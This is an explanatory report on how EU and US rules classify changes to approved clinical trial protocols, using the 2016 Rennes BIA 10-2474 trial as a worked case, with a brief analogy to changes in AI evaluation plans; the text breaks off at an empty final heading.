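# Substantial and non-substantial changes to clinical trial protocols, urgent safety measures, and changes to AI evaluation plans

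## Why approved trials need rules for changing them

A clinical trial tests a medicine in people. Before it can start, a medicines authority and an independent ethics committee examine its protocol, the document that fixes the trial's aims, design, participants, procedures and analysis. A trial can run for years, and its protocol may have to change after approval, for example because a side effect turns up or recruitment is slower than hoped. The law allows such changes, but some need a new approval before they are made. For others, the company only has to tell the authority or keep a record. If participants are in danger, the people running the trial may make the change immediately and explain it afterwards.

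### One trial and three changes

One example is a trial in Rennes, in western France, in which the Portuguese drug company BIAL tested how healthy volunteers tolerated BIA 10-2474, a compound meant to block an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. In one part of the trial, groups of eight took a daily dose for ten days (six took the drug, two a placebo), and each new group took a higher dose than the last. The protocol set doses of 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg, according to the *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) « Inhibiteurs de la FAAH »* (2016), written by an expert committee that the French medicines agency, ANSM, set up after the trial went wrong.

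In *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*, two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), reconstructed what happened at the fifth step. The 50 mg group started on 6 January 2016, and one volunteer went into hospital on the evening of 10 January. The next morning the clinic gave the other seven their sixth dose as usual, and that afternoon it agreed with BIAL to stop. The volunteer in hospital died some days later, and four others from the group developed neurological symptoms.

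The next three examples are changes to this trial, and the first two are invented. In the first, BIAL, the trial's sponsor, gets a new telephone number. A sponsor is the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing a trial. The new number doesn't make volunteers less safe or change any measurement, but an official who needs to reach BIAL urgently must have it. The European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025) gives a sponsor's contact details as an example of something the sponsor updates in the EU database without needing approval. The second change, correcting a typing error, matters even less. The sponsor records it and submits it with the next change that does need approval.

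The second change is a higher dose. Suppose BIAL had wanted to go on to 150 mg, above the protocol's ceiling. The reviewers had never considered that dose, so BIAL would have had to apply and wait. The European Commission's *Detailed guidance on the request to the competent authorities for authorisation* (2010), which applied at the time, lists a change of dosing among the amendments that are typically "substantial". BIAL needed no new permission for the actual rise from 20 to 50 mg because it was already in the protocol. It was a prespecified change, one whose trigger and content are already in the approved plan.

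The third change was stopping the dosing early. The protocol set ten days of dosing, and d'Autume and Duhamel found no conditions in it for stopping within a group, so ending on the sixth day departed from the approved plan. A volunteer was in hospital with a possible drug reaction, which was reason enough to stop without waiting for permission. Lawyers call such a step an urgent safety measure, which the sponsor takes without prior approval and then reports. The report reached the French agency late, on 14 January, three days after the stop. The inspectors counted that delay among three major failings, though they conceded that the French rules on the point were vague.

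### Who does what

BIAL hired Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, to conduct the trial as the investigator. FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the 1983 draft of the present American rules, divides the work in the same way. The sponsor initiates the trial and is responsible for it, and the investigator conducts it, directing the people who give participants the drug. BIAL also left Biotrial to obtain the authorisation, monitor the trial and manage the data, but as sponsor it remained responsible for those tasks. The inspectors thought that the unclear division of reporting duties between the two companies did not help them act quickly when the emergency came.

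Two bodies review a trial. The medicines authority (ANSM in France, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, in the United States) has the pharmacologists and toxicologists. The ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB, is there to protect the participants. Under the EU rules of the time, the authority judged the quality of the drug, the committee judged the clinic, the investigator and the written information for volunteers, and both looked at the protocol. In the Rennes case, ANSM asked about impurities, other enzymes and receptors the compound might bind to, and contraception for female volunteers. The committee, which sat in Brest, asked who should be allowed to take part and what volunteers would learn about the rising doses. D'Autume and Duhamel regretted that the final documents did not take more account of the committee's points, and that neither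 body had commented on how the doses would rise.

When a change comes up later, the sponsor makes the initial decision about how to handle it. The European Commission said this in 2010 and again in 2025. So the sponsor, which has the most to gain from a quick answer, sorts the changes, and the authority often sees only those the sponsor has judged worth sending.

### What the approval covers

An approval is permission to run one particular trial. It does not endorse the drug, and under the older EU rules it did not count as advice on the rest of the development programme. The sponsor submits an application form, the protocol, a dossier on the drug's manufacture and quality, and a brochure for investigators that summarises the findings of animal studies and any earlier human studies. The protocol is the core document because the others exist to justify it. For example, the authority cannot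 judge whether toxicity in monkeys is acceptable without knowing what dose people will get and for how long. The applicant also signs a statement that the trial will follow the protocol, which is in effect what the authority approves.

If a trial changes enough, its original authorisation no longer covers it. The European Commission now treats a trial with a new main objective, or an unplanned new drug, as a new trial that needs its own authorisation. Most changes are much smaller. The inspectors examined four versions of the Rennes protocol. The last two are dated after the trial was authorised on 26 June 2015, one of them in October, when volunteers were already taking the drug.

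The approval also covers decisions the protocol leaves open, and in Rennes these mattered more than any amendment. BIAL and Biotrial decided together when to move to the next dose, based on the safety and blood-level data they had. They went from 20 to 50 mg before they had blood-level results from the 20 mg group. The inspectors found this choice insufficiently cautious, but also found that the protocol broke no rule. Stricter rules for changes would not have caught this step, because it required no change to the protocol.

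### The two interests

According to FDA's draft, review in every phase of testing aims to assure the safety and rights of participants. In phases 2 and 3, where sponsors test whether a drug works, it also aims to ensure that the science is good enough to judge the drug. The European rules protect the same two things, and a change is substantial under them if it is likely to affect either one significantly. A change often affects both, but it can affect only one.

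A change to a trial can put participants at greater risk without affecting the data. At the first dose in Rennes, 0.25 mg, two volunteers took their capsules first, one the drug and one a placebo, and the other six followed 24 hours later. If BIAL had dosed all eight together, it would have collected the same blood samples from the same people at the same times after dosing, and the analysis would have come out the same. But if the compound had been severely toxic at that dose, six people would have taken it instead of one.

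For the reverse, imagine a later trial of a painkiller. The protocol names one measurement, the primary endpoint, for judging the drug. After seeing the results, the sponsor swaps it for another that looks better. No patient is worse off, since all of them have already finished, but the finding is close to worthless. Suppose the drug does nothing and the sponsor can choose from twenty independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% when the endpoint is fixed in advance.

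Data of this kind matter to people outside the trial, who will take the drug or go without it based on the result. They also matter, in a way, to the participants, who accept some risk on the understanding that somebody will learn something from the trial.

### What review costs, and what its absence would cost

Under the rules that governed the Rennes trial, an ethics committee had up to 35 days to give its opinion on a substantial amendment, and the Commission invited national authorities to keep to the same limit. That is a long time in an early trial. In Rennes, the 20 mg group took its last dose on 18 December and the 50 mg group started 19 days later. The expert committee later argued that BIAL should have revised its dose plan once results from volunteers came in, since the drug already blocked its target enzyme almost completely at 5 mg. If BIAL had submitted a more cautious plan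 on 18 December, and the reviewers had treated it as substantial and used their full 35 days, the answer would have come on 22 January. A sponsor in that position can wait, at some expense, but the delay is worse in a trial that is treating patients. Until the answer arrives, the trial may continue under the old documents, so a sponsor who wants to exclude patients with weak kidneys, for example, must either keep enrolling them or stop recruiting. If every improvement means a month's wait, some sponsors will keep a protocol they know to be second best, although nobody intends the rules to encourage this.

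In 2010, the European Commission warned sponsors against over-reporting changes. It also listed extra safety monitoring, when a sponsor adds it as a precaution, among the changes that typically need no approval. Reviewers have limited time, and reviewing a new telephone number leaves them less of it to review a new dose.

Letting sponsors change approved trials freely would undermine both the regulator's review and the volunteers' consent. ANSM took 57 days to review the Rennes application and sent back several rounds of questions. If BIAL could have rewritten the doses the following week, the agency would have reviewed a different trial from the one BIAL ran. The volunteers' consent would also have lost its basis, since they agreed to the trial as the documents described it.

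### How the rules developed

The American rules came first. FDA published a draft in 1983 and the final version in 1987, and the requirement to file protocol amendments dates from these rules. The draft already treated changes differently depending on what was at stake. In a phase 1 trial, sponsors could wait until the annual report to report a design change that did not affect critical safety checks. For phases 2 and 3, the agency asked sponsors to anticipate likely departures and include the alternatives in the original protocol, which is the idea behind prespecified changes. Sponsors also had to commit that investigators would submit every proposed change to the IRB and would not deviate from the plan without its approval, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants.

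The European Union followed with Directive 2001/20/EC, adopted in April 2001. It let sponsors amend a protocol after the trial had started but required them to report "substantial" amendments. These were amendments that were substantial and likely to affect participants' safety or the interpretation of the scientific documents, or that were "otherwise significant". This definition gave sponsors little help in classifying a particular change. The Commission's 2010 guidance replaced it with a clearer test, under which an amendment was substantial if it was likely to have a significant impact on either participants' safety or physical or mental integrity, or the scientific value of the trial. The guidance also listed typical substantial and non-substantial amendments, and it barred authorities and ethics committees from demanding to see the non-substantial ones.

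The Commission held that a new telephone number for the sponsor's contact person was not an amendment, but it still asked sponsors to make sure that the authority knew of the change as soon as possible. Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, which has applied since January 2022, put such changes in a separate class, which sponsors enter in the database because supervisors need the information. The Regulation also replaced the term "amendment" with "modification". Its definition of a substantial modification refers to participants' safety or rights, whereas the guidance referred to safety and integrity.

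### The same question in AI testing

A similar problem arises with an AI evaluation plan, a document agreed before testing that sets out which model the testers will examine, on what tasks and by what method, and which result leads to which decision. The reviewer is the body outside the development team that agrees to the plan, such as a testing institute or an auditor. In an invented example, the model gets a hundred computer-intrusion tasks with ten attempts at each, and the developer must add safeguards before release if the model solves more than twenty tasks, which is the decision threshold. During testing, somebody wants to change the plan because the developer has finished a newer version of the model, the test software crashes on some tasks, or the answers to others have appeared online. Cutting ten attempts to one would probably lower the same model's score, and a decision to release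 it would then rest on a test the reviewer never agreed to. But requiring the reviewer to approve every repaired crash would delay the work needlessly. Medicines law does not govern these changes and is only an imperfect analogy, since most AI evaluations have no participants whom a change could endanger.

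## How the EU rules sort changes to a trial

In the European Union, a sponsor must get approval before making a substantial modification to a trial, unless the change is an urgent safety measure. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines a substantial modification in Article 2(2)(13) as a change to any aspect of a trial that is made after the authorities have decided on the trial and is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability and robustness of the data. A change that is not substantial needs at most an entry in the EU database.

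### What the definition covers

The words "any aspect" cover more than the protocol. They include the hospitals where the trial runs, the doctors in charge, the information participants receive and the insurance that covers them. Annex IV of the European Commission's Questions and Answers on the Regulation lists examples of substantial modifications, including a new insurer, a different payment to participants and significant changes to recruitment advertisements. Article 15 of the Regulation adds two examples that have the force of law, a new trial site and a new principal investigator (the person who leads the team at a site). ANSM's *Avis aux promoteurs d'essais cliniques de médicament* (2025), the French agency's instructions for sponsors, allows a sponsor to appoint a replacement without waiting if a principal investigator dies or falls seriously ill.

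The definition also requires the change to come after a decision under one of five articles, which cover the first authorisation, the later addition of a country, and earlier substantial modifications. While the first application is under review, the sponsor can revise the protocol in reply to the reviewers' questions, and the revision becomes part of the application.

The timing is less clear for a trial in several countries, because their decisions may come on different days. The European Commission holds that, for documents all the countries assess together, the sponsor must wait for the last country to decide. In December 2025 it proposed a reform, the European Biotech Act, under which a change would count as a modification once at least one country had decided on the first application. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026), which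 prints the old and new wording together, shows that the two grounds would stay the same. The reform is still a proposal, and Thacker, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *The EU's Biotech Act (Part 2)*, expect further amendments and give 2028 as a possible date for it to take effect.

Because the test uses the word "likely", it depends on what the sponsor could expect when it made the change, not on what happened afterwards. For example, the European Commission classes reducing the number of participants' scheduled visits as a substantial change, and it remains substantial even if nobody is harmed.

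The Regulation doesn't say how probable an effect must be to count as "likely", which causes trouble with rare dangers. If a change raises each participant's risk of liver failure from 0.1% to 1% in a trial with twenty people, all twenty are certainly less safe from the day of the change, even though the chance that none of them suffers liver failure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A sponsor might cite that 82% to argue that the change is unlikely to matter, but this confuses safety with injury. The European Commission's examples fit this reading. New toxicology data require a substantial modification if they are likely to affect the assessment of risk and benefit, and nobody has to show that an injury is probable.

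"Substantial" is the hardest word to apply because the definition is circular, explaining a substantial modification by its substantial impact. The European Commission also uses the word "significant" but sets no general threshold. Its examples show that the impact need not be harmful. Adding or removing an independent board that monitors the data during a trial is a substantial modification. The Commission illustrates how sponsors should describe a substantial modification with a new criterion that excludes people from a trial because the drug may damage the liver.

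Extra monitoring typically needed no approval under the 2010 guidance, but the rules are now stricter. Under Annex IV, a new monitoring procedure is a substantial change if it is likely to significantly affect safety, the burden on participants or the trial's scientific value. Taking more blood samples can be enough. The rule is milder for low-intervention trials, which test medicines already on the market, used under their licence or on the basis of published evidence, with minimal extra risk from the trial's own tests. In those trials, if an additional procedure adds no more than minimal risk or burden and no authority has asked for it, the sponsor only has to enter it in the database.

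### Two grounds, either of which is enough

The definition joins its two grounds with "or", so a change can be substantial even if it doesn't affect the trial data. The European Commission gives the example of moving participants' personal data to a server outside the EU. The doses, blood samples and analysis stay the same, but the move affects who may see participants' medical records and under which law. The definition uses the word "rights" where the 2010 guidance used "integrity", which makes it much easier to include a change of this kind.

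An unplanned interim analysis, in which the sponsor looks at the results halfway through the trial, is an example of the other ground. Participants notice nothing, but if the sponsor can stop and declare success at that point, an ineffective drug has an extra chance of passing by luck. Annex IV lists adding or removing an interim analysis as substantial, unless it is already in the protocol.

The Regulation defines neither "reliability" nor "robustness". Roughly, data are reliable if the measurements are accurate and complete, and robust if the conclusion still holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions or the analysis. Most changes to a trial that damage one also damage the other, so the lack of definitions probably matters little.

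The definition of a substantial modification refers to participants' "safety or rights" but not to their dignity or well-being. Article 3 of the Regulation, which sets the conditions for any trial, protects all four. An extra hour of questionnaires at each visit might make participants' lives worse without endangering them or infringing a right. The European Commission fills part of this gap by considering the burden on participants when a sponsor adds a monitoring procedure, although the definition does not mention burden.

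### The three classes and their paperwork

Under the Regulation, sponsors can submit a change either by applying for approval of a substantial modification or by updating the database under Article 81(9). The European Commission's Questions and Answers add a third class for changes that need neither. The Questions and Answers are not legally binding, and only the European Court of Justice can interpret the Regulation authoritatively, but national authorities refer sponsors to them.

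Version 7 of the Questions and Answers, from January 2025, appears to be the latest. HPRA's *New and updated clinical trial guidelines published in EudraLex Volume 10* (2025), from the Irish medicines authority, lists several clinical trial documents that the European Commission revised in October 2025, and the Questions and Answers are not among them. The sorting can change from one version to the next without any change in the law. For instance, version 6.9 revised how Annex IV treats an extension of a trial authorisation's validity.

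For a **substantial modification**, the sponsor files an application through the EU database, the Clinical Trials Information System, and waits for a decision. The application includes a description of the change, the reasons for it and two versions of each affected document, one with the changes marked and one clean. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's authority for vaccines and biological medicines, does not accept "clarification" or "upon request of the authority" as a sufficient reason on its own (*Subsequent Modifications*).

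A **supervision-relevant change** has no substantial impact, but the authorities need the information to oversee the trial. The sponsor enters it in the database, keeps the entry up to date, and does not have to wait for a reply. The European Commission allows this only if the change does not bring other changes that need approval. For example, a sponsor that changes its name but remains the same legal entity updates the database. The sponsor must apply for approval if a different company takes over the trial and brings new insurance and a new legal representative in the EU.

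A **non-substantial modification** has no substantial impact, and the authorities do not need to know about it to supervise the trial. Correcting a typing error is one example. The sponsor records the change in the trial master file, the collection of documents that inspectors may ask to see, and includes it in the next application for a substantial modification. The cover letter lists such changes but need not describe them in detail. If the authorities reject that application, the old documents apply again and the sponsor has to resubmit the non-substantial changes with the next application.

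The next application also has to concern the same part of the dossier as the change. The countries jointly assess Part I, which contains the protocol, the investigator's brochure and the information on the drug. Each country separately assesses its own Part II, which contains documents on matters such as consent, sites and insurance. A sponsor therefore cannot submit a corrected typing error in a consent form with an application that concerns only the protocol. If no suitable application follows, the correction stays in the master file.

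The names can mislead newcomers. The database has a form called "non-substantial modification", but the Dutch Central Committee on Research Involving Human Subjects (CCMO) warns in *Types of modifications* that the form is meant for changes relevant to supervision, so it is the wrong way to report a typing error.

### Changes that look alike

The table below sorts twelve changes from Annex IV into the three classes. The European Commission seldom gives reasons in that annex, so most of the reasons in the last column come from applying the definition.

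| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator's brochure gains new toxicity data that affect the balance of risk and benefit | Substantial | The data bear directly on participants' safety |
| The brochure gets its annual update, with nothing new on safety, efficacy or the balance of risk and benefit | Supervision-relevant | The risk is the same, but authorities need the current brochure |
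| The sponsor adds a serious reaction to the list of expected reactions | Substantial | New cases of that reaction no longer count as unexpected |
| The sponsor changes the layout of that list | Non-substantial | The same reactions count as expected |
| The trial as a whole will enrol more people than planned | Substantial | More people bear the risk, and the precision of the result changes |
| One country enrols more people and another fewer, with the same total | Non-substantial | The number at risk and the precision stay the same |
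| Each participant will take the drug for longer | Substantial | Exposure to the drug rises |
| The trial will last much longer, with the same treatment, visits and definition of its end | Supervision-relevant | Nobody takes more of the drug, but authorities need the new end date |
| A new hospital joins | Substantial | The authorities have not yet judged whether the site is suitable |
| A hospital closes its trial site | Non-substantial | There is no new site to assess |
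| The sponsor replaces a secondary endpoint | Substantial | It alters which results the trial must deliver |
| The sponsor drops an exploratory endpoint, with no significant effect on how the trial runs | Non-substantial | The main conclusions do not rest on it |

The two brochure updates show why a change's class cannot depend on the type of document. The database cannot detect which kind of change a new brochure contains, so the sponsor can upload it by either route and has to choose the right one. A brochure update can need approval even without a new experiment. If a sponsor rereads an old animal study and decides that a finding it had dismissed could indicate a danger, the European Commission treats the new interpretation like new data.

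It makes sense to require approval for additions to the list of expected reactions. Although an addition warns doctors, a sponsor that could extend the list alone could reduce the number of warnings the authorities receive. The list serves as reference information: under the Regulation, a serious reaction is unexpected when its nature, severity or outcome does not match it, and sponsors have special duties to report unexpected ones. Once liver inflammation is on the list, a further case that fits the description no longer triggers those duties.

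Annex IV does not always make clear how to classify a change. In it, the European Commission lists "any change" in the total number of participants as substantial unless the protocol provides for it, but also lists an insignificant increase or decrease as non-substantial. If a trial of 2,000 people enrols two more, the sponsor can cite Annex IV for either classification. The definition of a substantial change favours treating the increase as non-substantial, because two extra people will hardly affect the precision of the result.

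Annex IV classes closing a site as non-substantial without qualification. This is reasonable if the site never enrolled anyone, but if thirty patients are in the middle of treatment there, the closure may interrupt their care or deprive the trial of much of its data. The annex's examples are not exhaustive, and the Commission asks for case-by-case assessment, so a careful sponsor would still check such a closure against the definition of a substantial change.

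### When a change makes a new trial

Some changes are too large to be a substantial modification, and the sponsor has to apply for a new trial instead. These include a new main objective or an unplanned new drug, as mentioned in the previous section. The European Commission also counts a change of the primary endpoint, in all phases of testing, and the addition of a treatment or placebo group that is both unplanned and unjustified.

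This limit makes sense because reviewers weigh a trial's risks against what can be learned from it. Suppose they approve a trial of a drug with unpleasant side effects because it will show whether the drug prevents strokes. If the sponsor then decides to measure only blood pressure, participants face the same side effects for a less useful result, and the reviewers' original judgement no longer applies.

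The European Commission's guidance is inconsistent about changes to the primary endpoint. The main text says that such a change creates a new trial, but Annex IV lists "change of primary or secondary endpoint" as the first example of a substantial modification to the protocol. ANSM repeats the Annex IV entry in its own table. A sponsor that relies on Annex IV or ANSM's table would apply to modify the existing trial, while one that relies on the main text would submit an application for a new trial.

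A sensible way to reconcile them is to ask whether the trial still answers the same question, though the Commission does not draw the line there. Under this test, measuring blood pressure after 16 weeks instead of 12 would be a substantial modification, and replacing blood pressure with strokes would make a new trial. The Commission's main text mentions no exception for small changes to a primary endpoint. It separately lists a new way of measuring the same primary endpoint, such as using a different device to take blood pressure, as substantial. A sponsor that wants to alter the endpoint itself would be wise to ask the authorities first.

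Extra treatment groups are easier to classify. Annex IV counts adding a group that is not in the protocol as a substantial modification, and the main text requires a new application only if the addition is also unjustified. A sponsor with a good scientific reason can therefore apply to modify the existing trial, although the authorities may disagree about how good the reason is.

### When small changes add up

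A sponsor could try to avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones. To address this, the European Commission states that several changes relevant to a trial's supervision can together amount to a substantial modification. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut tells sponsors the same.

Hiring a new contractor and moving tasks between contractors are both supervision-relevant changes. A sponsor might, for example, hire a small company to store blood samples, give it the laboratory analysis three months later, and in the autumn hand it the management of all the trial's data. Each change looks minor as a separate database entry, but by the end of the year the reliability of the results depends largely on a company that was not in the original application. The sponsor should then ask whether the combined change is substantial.

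The European Commission does not specify how many changes to add up or over what period. It also does not mention non-substantial modifications in this rule, although these can add up too. For example, an increase of less than 10% in a trial's duration is non-substantial. If a sponsor extends a 36-month trial by 9% three times, the trial lasts 36 × 1.09³, or about 46.6 months, which is over 29% longer than first planned. This is a significant increase over the first plan, so the sponsor should at least record it in the database. The first plan is the better baseline, because if each extension were measured against the latest version, a sponsor could keep extending the trial by less than 10% without the increase ever counting as significant.

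Substantial modifications can also add up, and the European Commission asks sponsors to consider whether a combination of them has produced a new trial. If a sponsor changes the patient group one year, the dose the next and the length of treatment after that, the authorities may approve each change and still end up supervising a trial very different from the one in the original application.

### Changes the protocol already allows

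Even a large change may need no new application if the authorised protocol describes it in advance. This matters most in trials with an adaptive design, where the sponsor plans from the start to adjust the trial as results come in, for instance by dropping a dose that does not work.

Suppose a protocol sets a target of 200 patients and says that, after the first 100, a statistician will check how much the measurements vary. If they vary more than expected, the sponsor may recruit up to 300, following a formula in the protocol. The number of patients needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the standard deviation is 14% higher than expected, the formula gives 200 × 1.14², or about 260. The sponsor can recruit the additional 60 without applying for approval, although an unplanned increase of that size would be a substantial change. The sponsor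 would need approval to recruit 350, because the protocol's limit is 300.

Annex IV lists interim analyses, new treatment groups and additional trial periods as substantial only if the authorised protocol does not already provide for them. The justification is that the reviewers have seen the change and could have objected to it. This holds only if the protocol is specific enough. The European Commission refers to changes that the protocol describes and specifies. A reviewer could not tell from a sentence allowing the sponsor to "adjust the sample size as necessary" how many people might take the drug or why.

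Even a precise plan has the weakness that reviewers must approve a step before they see the data it will depend on, as with the dose increase from 20 to 50 mg in the Rennes trial. Under the current Regulation, the authorities in the assessing countries can require the sponsor to apply for a substantial modification before making a particular prespecified change.

The authorities can also authorise a trial on condition that the sponsor later submits data that do not exist yet. In a trial like the one in Rennes, they could ask for blood-level results from the 20 mg group before the 50 mg group starts. If the authorities don't specify how to submit such data, the sponsor decides whether to upload them as a supervision-relevant change or as part of a substantial modification. If the results were worrying, the authorities could demand a substantial modification.

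### Why the sponsor classifies

The sponsor makes all these judgements first, because it knows why it wants the change and which other documents the change affects. A new laboratory, for example, might be a routine replacement in one trial and the only place that can measure the primary endpoint in another. If the authorities had to classify every change themselves, they would have to read them all, including corrected typing errors, and much of the benefit of sorting would be lost.

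But the sponsor also gains from a quick answer, and under the current rules a substantial modification can delay the sponsor's next application for the same trial. Even an honest team that has to restart recruitment by Monday will find it easier to believe that a new inclusion criterion hardly changes the patient group.

The required paperwork does little to correct this bias. For a substantial modification, the sponsor must explain the change and give scientific reasons. For a non-substantial one, the European Commission asks only for a record in the master file and, later, a line in a cover letter, but not for the reason the change needed no approval. The authorities therefore receive the least explanation for the changes where a wrong decision would be hardest to notice. A short written reason for each non-substantial change would take little effort, and an inspector could check it.

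Supervision-relevant changes are less of a worry because they appear in the database, where an authority can see them and take corrective measures if the sponsor has misused that route. A sponsor that fears trouble with an inspector may also make the opposite mistake and apply for approval of changes that do not need it.

The European Commission encourages sponsors to contact the competent authorities when they are in doubt. This is useful for a problem like the primary endpoint, where the written guidance supports two answers. It protects less well against the conflict of interest, because asking is voluntary and the sponsor must first have doubts. The advice also sets no deadline for a reply and does not cover disagreements between authorities in two countries. A sponsor in a hurry may therefore find it simpler to apply for a substantial modification than to ask whether it needs one.

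## How the US rules sort changes to a drug trial

Before making an important change to a drug trial in the United States, a sponsor must tell FDA and get approval from the IRB, the American ethics committee. The sponsor doesn't have to wait for FDA's answer. The FDA requirements are in part 312 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), which the agency has revised several times since.

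To test an unapproved drug in people, a sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with FDA. The application includes the trial protocols, a general plan for the coming year, and laboratory and animal data. The IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA objects or lets the trial start sooner, so even the first trial can begin without formal approval. One IND can include protocols for several trials of the same drug, and the sponsor updates it by filing amendments.

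### Three protocol amendments

Section 312.30 covers new protocols, changes to a protocol and new investigators.

A sponsor files a **new protocol** when it wants to run a trial that no protocol in the IND covers. For example, a company that has tested a drug in asthma and now wants to try it in chronic bronchitis would have to apply for authorisation of a new trial in the EU. In the United States, it can send FDA the new protocol, with a short description of the most clinically significant differences from the earlier ones, and start once the IRB has approved it. There is no new 30-day wait unless FDA has made the IND inactive, for instance because nobody has entered a trial under it for two years. A trial that will enrol emergency patients without their consent needs a separate IND and FDA's written authorisation.

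For a **change in protocol**, the sponsor briefly describes the change, identifies the submission that contained the protocol, and cites any technical data that support the change. For example, a sponsor that wants patients to take a drug for much longer should cite the animal tests that support the longer exposure, according to *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the explanation FDA published with the final rules in 1987. Universities may ask their own researchers for more. *Protocol Amendments*, from the University of California, San Francisco, also asks for the revised protocol and the reasons for the change.

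The rule for a **new investigator** is more relaxed. The sponsor can add a doctor to an existing trial, ship the drug and let the doctor start work, as long as it notifies FDA within 30 days. In the EU, a new principal investigator is a substantial modification, so the authorities must normally agree first. The US rules instead rely on the sponsor to select only qualified investigators and to collect a signed statement from each before the work begins. If the sponsor chooses badly, an unqualified doctor could treat patients for a month before FDA is notified. The filing must also name the IRB that reviews the study at the new site, because the 30 days apply only to FDA.

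### A test that depends on the phase

In phases 2 and 3, a sponsor must file an amendment for any change that significantly affects participants' safety, the scope of the investigation or the scientific quality of the study. In phase 1, when people first take the drug, the sponsor must file one only for changes that significantly affect participants' safety.

Suppose a sponsor wants to drop a test of reaction times. In a phase 1 trial, it can do so without an amendment if it included the test only to learn more about how the drug acts and no safety decision depends on the result. In a phase 3 trial of a drug against sleepiness, reaction time might be the main measure of success. Dropping the test would then ruin the study, so the sponsor would have to file an amendment first.

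The distinction matches FDA's review, which judges scientific quality mainly in phases 2 and 3 because those results have to support a decision on marketing the drug. Phase 1 trials are small, generally 20 to 80 people, and their protocols can be outlines that give full detail only where safety depends on it. But phase 1 is also supposed to yield enough information about how the body handles the drug to design a sound phase 2 trial, so a phase 1 change that harms nobody but spoils the data on drug levels in the blood could lead to a badly chosen dose in phase 2.

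FDA's web page *IND Application Reporting* lists safety, scope and scientific quality as grounds for a protocol amendment, but omits that the last two apply only in phases 2 and 3. A sponsor that relied on the page could file phase 1 amendments that the regulation does not require.

The regulation gives these examples of changes that need an amendment:

- any increase in the dose, or in how long each participant takes the drug, beyond the current protocol
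- any significant increase in the number of participants
- any significant change in the design, such as adding or dropping a control group
- a new test or procedure meant to improve monitoring for a side effect or reduce its risk
- dropping a test meant to monitor safety

The wording is strictest for dose increases. A rise from 100 to 105 mg is on the list even if the sponsor thinks it trivial, whereas an increase in the number of participants has to be significant. A lower dose is not on the list, so the sponsor must apply the general test. In phase 3, too low a dose could make an effective drug look ineffective, which affects scientific quality. In phase 1, a lower dose will often need no amendment.

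The list does not distinguish between trial phases, so it is unclear whether adding or dropping a control group in a phase 1 trial requires an amendment. In its 1987 explanation, FDA wrote that a phase 1 change affecting only scope or scientific quality needs no amendment if it does not significantly affect safety. On that reading, a phase 1 sponsor can drop its placebo group without an amendment, provided that it does not need the group to recognise side effects.

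Unlike the American test, the EU definition is also the same for every trial phase and covers participants' rights as well as their safety. Moving medical records to a server abroad can be a substantial modification in the EU, but would be hard to fit into FDA's test for an amendment. In the United States, such a change is mainly a matter for the IRB, which has to consider privacy and confidentiality.

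### Two conditions, in either order

A sponsor can make a change that needs an amendment once it has submitted the change to FDA and the IRB has approved it, in either order. Several commenters had read FDA's 1983 draft as requiring IRB approval before submission, so the agency reworded the final rule to clarify this.

The first condition requires only that the sponsor submit the change to FDA "for its review", so FDA does not have to finish or even start the review. One commenter wanted FDA to answer sponsors' questions about an amendment within 15 days so that trials would not stall. FDA declined to set a deadline, reasoning that an amendment does not need its prior approval, so a trial should not have to wait for its answer. A sponsor that wants FDA's opinion can ask specific questions in the amendment. FDA's comments are advice that the sponsor may ignore, unless FDA also orders a halt.

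A sponsor can therefore file an amendment on Monday and make the change on Tuesday if the IRB has already agreed. But the IRB, the only body that must approve the change in advance, may know less pharmacology than FDA. An IRB can compensate by waiting for FDA's review. Penn State's *Reporting Under IND (Protocol Amendments)* warns researchers that FDA does not issue approvals for amendments, but that an IRB may ask for documentation of FDA's review and withhold its own approval until the document arrives. The researcher then has to request the document from FDA, which has no deadline for supplying it.

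### How FDA can stop a change

FDA stops trials mainly through the clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. While a running study is on hold, the sponsor may not recruit new participants and give them the drug. People already in the study should stop taking it unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

In any phase, FDA can impose a hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, the IND contains too little information to judge the risks, the investigators are unqualified, or the investigator's brochure is misleading. In phases 2 and 3, it can also impose a hold on scientific grounds, but only if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". This standard is harder to meet than the test for filing an amendment. A sponsor that replaces a good secondary endpoint with a mediocre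 one may have to report the change because it lowers the trial's scientific quality, but FDA might have no ground for a hold if the trial can still answer its main question.

Sponsors have another reason to respect FDA's view of the science: they will later need its permission to sell the drug. Before phase 3, a sponsor can meet FDA and agree on the design of its main studies. If the sponsor runs them as agreed, FDA presumes that their aims and design are good enough for a marketing application, unless there is a significant scientific development. A sponsor that departs from the agreed design risks losing that presumption.

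Before ordering a hold, FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can give the order by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Once the sponsor has asked in writing for the hold to end and has answered every point, FDA has 30 days to reply. The trial cannot resume until FDA says so, even if the agency misses that deadline.

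The weakness of this arrangement is that a hold may come after participants have been exposed to the change. If 40 patients start a higher daily dose and an FDA reviewer finds a problem two weeks later, they will have taken 560 doses by then. A hold also applies to whole studies, even when the problem is a single change. In practice, the talks before a hold let the sponsor withdraw the change and keep the trial running.

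### What FDA learns later

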